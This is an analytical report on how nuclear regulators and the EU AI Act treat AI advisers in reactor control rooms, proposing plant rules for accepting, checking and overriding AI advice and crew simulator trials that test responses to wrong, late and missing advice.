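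Those four factors would work quite well for assessing an AI emergency adviser, and a new leak-diagnosis tool would score badly on nearly all of them. The NRC hasn't extended the approach that far. In early November 2026, it still described the 2024 review as a foundation for future work on guidance and inspection. Readers looking for rules could also misread the agency's newer *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, which covers the NRC's own use of AI.

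The NRC's terminology has changed more than its requirements. After an executive order of September 29, 2026, the agency began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page uses both terms for the same technologies. The statement that the framework is generally sufficient to accommodate AI now uses "SI" instead, but it still refers to the same 2024 report, so it is not a finding that the rules could handle machines far more intelligent than people. Anyone searching NRC documents now has to try both terms.

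### Britain's general duty

British nuclear law sets goals and lets the company operating the plant choose how to meet them. The company must show that it has made risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it must keep adding protection until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. This duty applies to AI, although it doesn't mention AI specifically.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and nuclear companies jointly examined two proposed uses of AI, both for sorting images, before anyone applied for permission. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with British rules. This is mildly encouraging for AI that advises operators in emergencies, but sorting images poses few of the same problems. The findings aren't a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

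ONR notes that few nuclear sites worldwide use AI in operations, particularly to support safety functions, and that the industry may lack agreed methods for showing that AI is dependable. It suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks. For instance, the owner of an AI diagnostic adviser might at first limit its use to accidents that leave the crew plenty of time to check its advice.

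### RegLab's mock safety case

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has tried something similar internationally. Its RegLab project brings regulators, plant companies and technology developers together to examine a hypothetical use of new technology. About 30 people met in Toronto on October 23 and 24, 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The project reported on its first cycle in April 2026.

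Participants in an OECD NEA project chose to examine AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they started from a problem statement, developed the use, and wrote a mock case for its safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, which they then examined over two workshops. Nobody built or tested the software, so the exercise produced a view of what evidence would be persuasive but no evidence about how well the software performs.

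The participants concluded that explaining the AI's output isn't enough where an error could seriously affect safety. This agrees with the experiments in which explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says the participants wanted justifications that could be quantified and audited, with other layers of protection remaining in place. They also asked for independent verification of the data, records of where each item came from, and tight limits that keep the software within the conditions it was trained on.

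The group was most cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For this use, it called for diverse and redundant barriers, such as fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output. Similar checks could apply to an AI that advises operators in an emergency. For example, a simple calculation of how much water is entering and leaving the reactor could check a diagnosis of "no leak", as long as it used separate instruments from the AI.

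These are the joint conclusions of a mixed group, so they don't commit the regulators who took part. The group also recognised that giving regulators live access to plant data could shift legal responsibility, but it did not resolve this problem. It recommended working groups on how to test AI, the practical limits of its use, and the training that developers and plant staff need.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute hosted the second cycle in May 2026 on Jeju Island, South Korea. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) reports that about 40 participants from eight countries considered AI agents that plan maintenance, first under human supervision and then fully autonomously. A third cycle, on remote operation, was due later that year.

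### International standards

The International Atomic Energy Agency co-operates with RegLab through ISOP, its network on innovation for operating plants, which has a working group on AI. The network shares experience and imposes no requirements. France's regulator, ASNR, is working with the NRC and the German safety organisation GRS on language software for regulators. The NRC's part of the project uses such software to classify reports of past events, a very different task from advising a crew.

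The standards most likely to affect an AI adviser come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and predate the current interest in AI. Under IEC 61226, a plant sorts functions into categories by their importance to safety. IEC 60880 covers software for category A, the most important, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C. Other IEC standards deal with control-room design. IEC standards bind a plant only where its regulator or licence requires them.

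An owner has an incentive to put an adviser in a low category, on the grounds that the operator makes the decision. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest tougher questions: could the tool introduce a fault, could it miss an existing one, and can people verify its output by other means? If the crew could no longer find the right procedure without the adviser, the low category would be hard to defend.

The three regulators thought the nuclear industry was unlikely to have agreed AI standards soon. They were probably right, since Dennis reported a year later that professional societies' existing AI standards didn't readily address the gaps the NRC had found.

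### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit legal duty on human oversight. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
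- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The supplier builds some of them into the system and may leave others to the organisation using it. Article 26 also requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

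Article 14 mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations, so its drafters clearly had advisory systems in mind. But being aware of the bias is weak protection, as the flight simulator experiments with false engine alerts suggest. A stop function also does little when the system only gives advice. The most valuable provision is the power to disregard the output, though it is of little use if the crew has no independent reading on which to base a refusal.

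### Is a reactor adviser high-risk?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. An AI system that advises reactor operators would most likely qualify under the Act's list of critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used in supplying electricity. A second route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, but seems a poor fit for control-room software.

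The European Commission opened draft guidelines on the first route for comment until June 23, 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that three conditions must all hold: the system must be a safety component, it must serve the management or operation of the listed infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

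An emergency adviser has a strong case for meeting the first condition, because the draft counts detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function. Among its electricity examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes software that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. But it excludes software that warns a grid control centre about a possible outage, partly because a false warning wouldn't itself cause one. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a reactor, where the more dangerous error is a false reassurance that leads the crew to stop injection.

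The nuclear setting creates the greater doubt. Under a recital to the European Union's directive on critical entities, electricity generation can include the transmission parts of a nuclear plant but not the "specifically nuclear elements", which other treaties and laws cover. An AI that advises on core cooling deals with those elements. But the recital concerns which organisations a country designates, and a country might designate a large utility because of its other power stations. The third condition would then be met for the reactor too.

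The Commission gives no reactor example, so the classification remains unsettled. The recital seems the better guide to lawmakers' intent, and it suggests they meant to leave reactor safety to nuclear law. An owner would still be unwise to rely on that. Most of what Article 14 requires is good control-room design anyway, and it is much cheaper to include at the start than to add later.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for owners of high-risk AI advisers. The delay is 16 months for the critical-infrastructure route, to December 2, 2027, and 12 months for regulated products, to August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Software used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, but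 a system whose failure would endanger people still does.

A system on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the duties unless it is substantially modified, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A plant could therefore install an AI adviser in November 2027 and stay outside Article 14 for years. Whether retraining the model on new accident data would end that exemption is open to legal dispute.

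### One diagnostic adviser under these rules

At an existing American plant, the first legal hurdle for an AI adviser that tells the crew which steam generator has a broken tube would probably be 10 CFR 50.59, the general rule on changes to a plant. It lets the owner make a change without the NRC's approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria, such as creating the possibility of a new type of accident or causing a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. The owner can answer in words where numbers aren't available. This matters for AI because three regulators have stated that nobody can quantify an AI component's failure probability.

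| Text | Does it bind the owner? | What the owner has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Yes, at existing American plants | The change meets none of the eight criteria; otherwise the NRC must approve it |
| British risk duty | Yes, in Britain | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2, 2027, if the adviser is high-risk | The supplier's design allows effective oversight, and the overseers have the training and authority for it |
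| IEC standards | Where the regulator or licence requires them | The software meets the demands of its safety category |
| Three-regulator paper and RegLab | No | Nothing, though reviewers are likely to ask similar questions |

Much of the evidence would be the same in every country. The owner would have to describe what the adviser is for and which accidents it covers, and show that its training data represent them. The owner would also have to explain how the crew can check a diagnosis of "generator B" without using the adviser's data, and what happens after a software update. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that if a system keeps adapting, earlier test results can quickly become obsolete, so a model that stays fixed between approved updates would be far easier to defend.

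The texts cover authority in much less detail. If the supervisor thinks the leak is in generator C and the AI adviser names B, the existing rules leave the choice with the supervisor but don't specify how much checking must come first. They also don't require the crew to record that it followed the software, or settle whether an operator who followed wrong advice in good faith has failed in a duty. CNSC, ONR and NRC say only that a person "may or may not be responsible" for a machine's behaviour, and that this could have profound effects on operator licensing.

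Article 14 of the EU AI Act entitles the person overseeing the software to disregard its output. This would help little when the advice reaches the control room as an order from the emergency director. If an engineer in the technical support centre oversees the software, the article doesn't give the senior operator in the control room the right to disregard its output.

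## What should a plant's rules say, and how can they be tested?

Nuclear law doesn't specify how much people must check before they act on AI advice, so each plant has to write its own rules, preferably in its binding emergency plan. The plant can then test the rules and the software together by putting full crews on a simulator and giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Ten model rules

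The rules should first state what the AI adviser is for. In *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, Lee (2026) of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute recommends defining which events a support system can diagnose and under which plant conditions. Lee points out that this also defines the system's limits.

The ten rules below are proposed for an American plant whose AI adviser does not operate equipment. "New" marks anything that no existing requirement or published recommendation supports.

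| Subject | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The adviser makes recommendations only for accidents and plant conditions on an approved list | Lee recommends the list; withholding advice outside it is new |
| 2. Consulting | Anyone in the crew or the technical support centre may consult the adviser, but must tell the person in charge of the room before acting on its answer | New |
| 3. Accepting | Only someone who could order an action without the software may accept advice to take it | Existing chain of command, applied to AI |
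| 4. Checking | Whoever accepts important advice names the independent reading that supports it; advice to stop a protective action must also meet the procedure's own criteria | Existing practice for operators' own ideas; naming the reading is new |
| 5. Passing on | Anyone who gives an order based on AI advice tells the recipient so | New |
| 6. Disagreement | The crew keeps protective equipment running, unless the criteria for stopping it hold, and works from the procedures that restore safety functions | Calvert Cliffs' practice when a diagnosis is uncertain, extended to AI |
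| 7. Switching off | Any operator may clear the adviser from their own screen, and the supervisor may switch it off for the whole room, without asking anyone | New |
| 8. Withdrawal | The shift manager withdraws any function that fails a listed test | New |
| 9. Carrying on | The crew on duty must be able to complete every emergency procedure without the adviser | New |
| 10. Records | The software logs accepted and rejected advice in the same way, and the plant reviews both | New |

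Rule 2 also has to cover office software, such as a document-search tool that an engineer consults during an accident. The engineer should open the document the tool cites and confirm that it applies to this plant before passing anything on.

### Who accepts the advice at each stage

For roughly the first hour, the shift manager holds both operational and emergency command, and rule 3 is easy to apply. A reactor operator can accept a prompt to carry out the next step of the procedure. The supervisor decides whether to accept a diagnosis or a change of procedure. A departure from the licence needs at least a senior operator's approval.

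Once the emergency director takes over, they can accept advice on departing from the licence and, after fuel damage begins, on strategies such as venting the containment. The engineers who run the software should present its forecast and the evidence against it, then let the director decide whether to accept the advice. Otherwise the people who have spent an hour making the model work would also judge its forecast.

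Rule 5 prevents a senior operator from receiving an order without knowing that it came from software. Adding a short hold would help. If an order would remove a protection and the senior operator has a reading that contradicts it, the operator may state that reading, and the director must answer before confirming the order. The director still decides, so the operator has no veto. The hold shouldn't apply when a delay could uncover the fuel. At Fukushima, Yoshida had to pretend to obey an order he thought dangerous, and a formal hold would let someone in that position object openly.

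Disagreements will often involve the crew, the support centre and the AI. Suppose the crew believes that steam generator C has a broken tube, but the support centre's engineers and the AI have both diagnosed one in B. The engineers may have read the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, so the two may not be independent. The AI's agreement adds evidence only if it uses data that the engineers haven't already counted. The crew should ask for a reading that would show which generator has the broken tube, and keep both generators' readings in view until it has one.

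When speed is critical, Lee considers it undesirable for a support system to withhold its result until the operator has finished an independent diagnosis and asks for it. This is a fair objection to making the crew diagnose first, and a good reason for the rules to state the maximum time the display may hide the AI's diagnosis.

### Handover, withdrawal and return

The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC lists six questions to settle when people and AI share work. They still apply to an AI adviser that doesn't control any equipment, because it can take over tasks such as tracking the steps of a procedure. The paper doesn't answer the questions, so the answers here are this report's own.

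| What the regulators ask | Proposed answer for a diagnostic adviser |
|---|---|
| What must the operator know about the system? | Which accidents it covers, which gauges it uses and how it has failed in tests |
| How do people monitor it? | They compare its short forecasts with what the plant then does |
| How does it monitor itself? | It checks the age of its data and looks for combinations of readings outside its training |
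| How does anyone know that a person must step in? | A failed check removes the advice and puts a notice in its place |
| How does the work change hands? | The screen lists finished, current and remaining steps, and an operator acknowledges them |
| When and how can the AI resume? | When the shift manager agrees, after the crew has compared the software's picture of the plant with its own |

The tests for withdrawing the software's advice should be simple enough to apply without a meeting. If the software forecasts that the storage tank will reach its switching level between 04:10 and 04:20, and the tank gets there at 03:55, the crew should stop using its forecasts. They should also stop using any diagnosis that relies on a gauge they have found to be broken. The shift manager can leave unrelated functions running, since one bad level gauge is not a good reason to lose a useful alarm list.

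Plants should be more cautious about returning an AI adviser to service than about withdrawing it. If a data link failed and engineers have restored it, the adviser can resume once the crew has checked its list of completed steps. If the adviser wrongly recommended stopping injection, it should stay off for the rest of the emergency, because nobody will have time to find out why it was wrong and the model could repeat the mistake.

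CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that reactors using the same AI system could suffer a common-cause failure. A supplier that learns of dangerous advice at one plant should therefore tell every plant with that version within hours, and each plant should suspend the affected function until engineers have examined it. The warning from Davis-Besse never reached the crew at Three Mile Island, which is a good reason to insist on speed.

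### What makes people check?

A rule that operators must verify the advice probably won't achieve much by itself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simple simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right.

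The students followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Telling them in training that they *must* verify the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen or adding a second crew member. Only training about the errors people make with automation reduced this number. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

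Accountability is a more promising remedy. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment with a similar flight task. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance, and others their accuracy, response times or tracking of a moving target. Another group wasn't accountable for anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't have the same effect, so a plant that grades its crews mainly on how fast they finish a procedure shouldn't expect much protection from these errors.

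*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment with a similar result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to tell friend from enemy with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That comparison was post hoc, so it may only show that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. Imposing accountability may also have added little because all the pilots already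 felt responsible for the aircraft. The same may be true of senior reactor operators, who hold personal licences.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation, and nothing on how long the effect lasts. The thesis also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually works best when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. The second condition is hard to meet at a plant, because an operator whose managers have spent two years promoting the software can guess which decision they would prefer.

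### Do override records encourage deference?

Having to justify overrides may make operators defer to the AI, as noted earlier. The incentive is clear enough, but there seems to be no published experiment that tests this with reactor crews. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one's job?* describes a similar pressure in public administration, where daily routines push officials to agree with a tool so that they look diligent. That account is second-hand and concerns very different work, and it gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in a control room.

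A small calculation shows how badly a one-sided record could distort decisions. With *p* again the chance that the advice is right, let *a* be the personal cost to an operator of overriding advice that proves right, *b* the cost of following advice that proves wrong, and *w* the trouble of writing up an override. An operator who thinks only of these costs will override when:

*(1 − p) × b > p × a + w*

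Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is only 2 because the operator can say that he followed an approved system, and *w* is 1. The operator will then override only if the advice has less than about an 8% chance of being right. In the earlier example, the plant wanted its crew to refuse advice to stop injection unless it was at least 99% likely to be right.

Treating both mistakes alike helps but isn't enough. If *a* and *b* are equal and the operator has to write a line either way, the dividing point moves to 50%, so a self-protective operator would still stop injection on advice that was 90% likely to be right. The plant therefore has to judge whether the operator made the required check, regardless of the outcome. By that standard, an operator who rejected correct advice because the pressure was still falling did the job properly, while one who accepted correct advice without looking at the pressure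 did not, even though no harm followed.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no record of overrides | Operators have nothing to fear from the log | Nobody learns when the software was wrong |
| Log overrides only | Engineers get examples of possible errors | Refusing becomes the riskier choice for the operator |
| Log both automatically | The extra work no longer falls only on refusals | A log alone doesn't change how managers react |
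| Review acceptances as strictly as overrides | Unthinking acceptance can also have consequences | Acceptances are far more numerous |
| Keep the reviews away from pay and promotion | Operators can report doubts honestly | Some of the protective effect of accountability may disappear |

The best choice is probably automatic logging, with equally strict review of accepted and rejected advice. Equally strict should mean reviewing the same share of each. If crews accept 950 recommendations in a year of training and reject 50, reviewing 50 of each would cover every rejection but only about one in 19 acceptances. Plants should review all advice to remove a protection, whether or not the crew followed it, and sample the remaining acceptances and rejections at the same rate.

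Nobody should have to type an explanation during a real emergency. The supervisor can say the supporting reading aloud, as in "stopping injection, margin to boiling 40 degrees on the separate display", and the room's recorder can store it with the time. The crew can add the rest of the explanation after the plant is stable. Reviewers should see only what the crew could see at the time, because knowing the outcome makes almost any decision look obvious.

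### Validation with full crews

The US NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), or NUREG-0711, gives the agency's staff a detailed method for reviewing how an applicant has designed and tested a control room. It isn't legally binding, but the NRC still refers to this revision in its January 2026 guidelines for reviewing control-room interfaces.

The final test, called integrated system validation, covers the equipment, software, procedures and people together on a simulator that closely matches the plant. Participants should represent the people who will use the control room, so they should be licensed operators rather than engineers or instructors. The applicant shouldn't use members of the design team, people who took part in earlier evaluations or crews picked for their ability. It should also consider minimum, normal and maximum shift sizes.

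NUREG-0711 calls for test scenarios that include failed instruments, high workload, sudden changes in workload and contact with the technical support centre. Some should be designed to produce human errors, to test whether the crew can recover. The NRC warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from textbooks or sure to end well. One of its examples of a hard diagnosis is a broken steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have failed, which would also test an AI adviser well.

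An applicant can either send the NRC a plan with all the scenarios, measures and acceptance criteria before running the tests, or submit the finished results with a description of the method. For an AI adviser, sending the plan first is much better, because reviewers can then be sure that nobody changed the pass mark after seeing the scores. Each measure must be either pass/fail or diagnostic, which means it only helps explain what happened. Before the design is accepted, the applicant must resolve any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals.

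An AI adviser may need testing even if its owner argues that it isn't safety equipment. A paper from the Spanish company Tecnatom, in OECD NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), argues that limiting validation to safety systems could be too narrow, since changes to other systems can also alter operators' tasks or worsen their performance. The paper also warns that problems found in a final validation can be very hard to fix so late in a project. Plants should therefore test how a few crews respond to wrong advice while the designers can still change the screen.

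### A trial of right, wrong, late and missing advice

Aviation offers a useful precedent. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses a simulator study of crews dealing with an engine fire. An automated checklist told crews to shut down the wrong engine, while the engine instruments pointed to the other one. About 75% of the crews with that checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional paper checklist. Even a small trial can detect an effect that large.

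A reactor trial could use ten licensed crews and five accidents, such as a small leak, a broken steam generator tube and overcooling. Each crew would face every accident once, each time with a different version of the adviser. For the small leak, the versions might look like this.

| Version | What the adviser does | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the crew has only its normal displays and procedures | How well the crew performs unaided |
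| Right | Identifies the leak and points out that one injection pump hasn't started | Whether the crew uses good advice, and how much time it saves |
| Wrong | Calls the leak a false start and recommends stopping injection | Whether the crew checks the conditions for stopping |
| Late | Identifies the leak ten minutes after the crew needed to choose a procedure | Whether the crew waits for the software |
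| Silent | Never mentions the failed pump, although the display looks normal | Whether the crew finds the failure by itself |

The unaided runs matter because an adviser can cause some errors and still help overall. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an imperfect aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without one. But of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those without it missed 0.18. A trial that left out the silent version would show the overall benefit but not these added misses.

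The wrong advice should sometimes recommend an unnecessary action and sometimes recommend doing nothing. Skitka also gave 61 students a written scenario in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a reactor was overheating. The students could see both sources and showed no general preference for the computer. They tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially when failing to act could have released radioactivity. Crews with the same tendency might easily reject wrong advice to do nothing but accept wrong advice to act.

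When there are so few crews, the NRC recommends balancing the scenarios deliberately instead of assigning them at random. The planners should also vary when the wrong-advice run occurs, because a crew will be more suspicious after the software has misled it. Before the trial, each crew needs several sessions in which the adviser is as reliable as it would be at the plant. If a crew first uses the adviser in a test where it fails three times out of four, the result will be a poor guide to how a crew would act after seeing it work for two years.

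The main pass/fail measure should be whether the crew stops injection that the core needs and, if so, whether it restarts the pumps before an engineering analysis says that the fuel would be uncovered. A second could be whether the crew finds the failed pump within the time available. Observers should also record:

- the crew's diagnosis before and after the advice
- which independent readings it checked, and when
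- how often it followed or rejected right and wrong advice
- how well it could report the current state of the plant
- its workload.

In some additional runs, the wrong advice should arrive as an order from the emergency director. Test staff can play the support centre from a script, as NUREG-0711 allows, but they shouldn't play the supervisor. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) explains that controlled experiments with real operators are difficult because crews can reach a good outcome by many routes, and that NRC researchers have used a former operator as the supervisor to reduce this variation. That works well for studying a single task, but this trial has to measure the supervisor's decision.

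People independent of the supplier should choose the errors. The Halldale Group reports that simulator software from GSE will let instructors write scenarios in plain language with Nuclearn's AI, while Nuclearn uses simulator data to build decision support for operators. Writing scenarios this way could save instructors a lot of work. But if the same company's software helps write the tests and also gives the advice, both may miss the same kinds of accident.

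### How much can a few crews prove?

A few crews can expose a bad design, but they can't show that crews will almost never follow wrong advice. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is:

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even if 30 crews all rejected the wrong advice, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. If one of the 30 failed, it could be as high as about 15%. The ten-crew trial could at best rule out a rate above 26%.

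Giving six crews five wrong recommendations each also produces 30 runs, but they aren't independent, because a careful crew will tend to be careful every time. If runs by the same crew have a correlation of 0.3, a standard correction reduces the 30 runs to the equivalent of about 14 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 20%. Crews would also learn to expect wrong recommendations.

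Combining tests of the crews with tests of the software gives a more useful answer. Suppose the adviser passes 300 independent simulated leaks without wrongly recommending that the crew stop injection, and 30 crews all catch such advice when testers insert it. The 95% upper limits are about 1% for the software's rate of wrong advice and 9.5% for the crews' rate of missing it. Multiplying them gives an upper limit of slightly under one dangerous action per 1,000 leaks, with at least 90% confidence because both limits must hold. The calculation assumes that the simulated leaks resemble real ones and that the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the software's own. Testers could partly meet the second condition by inserting mistakes that the model made during development.

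The NRC tells applicants to allow a margin of error, since performance may vary more in the plant than in the tests, and to state the limits of their tests. One limit it mentions is that a simulator may not reproduce the conflict between production and safety, since keeping a simulated reactor shut down loses no money.

### Skill loss and deliberate failures

A crew that passes the trial may perform worse five years later. Bye shares Bainbridge's worry about operators who mostly monitor a machine. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* reports research that associated direct answers from AI with growing reliance, which later made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. The research wasn't about reactor crews, who train far more than most users of AI, but it is a good reason to keep measuring crews' performance after the trial.

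In each training cycle, every crew should handle at least one full emergency without the adviser and another in which the adviser fails partway through. Before installing the software, the plant should record how each crew performs unaided on a set of simulated accidents, then test it unaided on comparable ones every year. If performance falls below the original level, the plant should increase unaided practice or restrict the adviser until it recovers. This takes simulator time, but without the comparison, crews' unaided skill could decline for years before anyone noticed.

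CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that training may need to cover how to recognise an AI failure, how to step in and how to put the AI back into service. Experiencing failures in training seems to work better than being warned about them. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias most when it exposes operators to deliberate failures, although it doesn't eliminate the bias. The practice failures should include missing and late advice as well as wrong recommendations, because the training in Skitka's experiment reduced how often students followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed events.

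Stein's example of poor training is the American Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003. Its operators fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified them, and three people died. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system's classifications, which arose partly because training put too little emphasis on checking them independently. The operators had the authority to hold fire but little practice in deciding that the system was wrong.

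Bye's "wild idea" goes further than occasional failures by mixing good and bad advice in random order. He would use a language model's hallucinations as the errors, but adds that the idea may be too wild. It has some merit, because operators who know that the next recommendation may be false have a reason to check every one. In a related method, airport security inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, then tells screeners that the images were a test.

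An operator who believes false advice may shut off an injection pump, while a screener who believes a false image only searches a bag unnecessarily. Even harmless false advice in a working control room could lead a crew to dismiss a real warning as another test. It would also make the record of the software's accuracy unreliable, unless engineers could separate the planted errors from the genuine ones. Plants should therefore use false advice only in the simulator, on a system with no connection to the plant's own displays.

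Even in training, the proportion of bad advice matters. If half the advice is wrong, operators will learn to ignore the adviser, a bad habit to take back to a plant where it is usually right. Trainers could begin with frequent errors so that crews learn to recognize them, then make the errors rare. An error in the ninth session, after eight without one, would be much closer to what the crew will face at work.

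### Staffing

Managers may eventually argue that an adviser does enough work to let them remove a person from the shift. The remaining crew would keep all its legal authority but might have nobody free to use it. In the earlier example of a broken steam generator tube, two operators shared the work of isolating B and checking C. With one fewer operator, the supervisor has to either check C and stop watching the plant as a whole, or accept the software's answer.

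The evidence that automation saves enough effort to justify such a cut is weak. Watkins and colleagues compared procedure software that waited for an operator's consent with software that went ahead unless the operator objected. The second kind sped up responses in some tasks, but it didn't consistently reduce workload, and in some scenarios the operators felt more time pressure. An adviser that diagnoses accidents might save more work than this software, but somebody has to check each piece of advice, which adds a new task.

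In Skitka's experiment, a second person made no difference to automation bias, but that student watched the same screen, also had multiplication problems to solve, and had no separate duty to test the aid's instructions. The plant should therefore name one crew member to test the AI's instructions, ideally a shift technical advisor with no other job at that moment.

CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend considering a minimum level of qualification for jobs that AI assists, along with enough human redundancy. A plant could make this a firm rule by setting its minimum crew as the one needed to handle the hardest scenario it can expect with the AI adviser switched off. Before managers reduce the crew, the smaller crew should pass the wrong-advice trial and the unaided runs, including on a night shift before the technical support centre is staffed.
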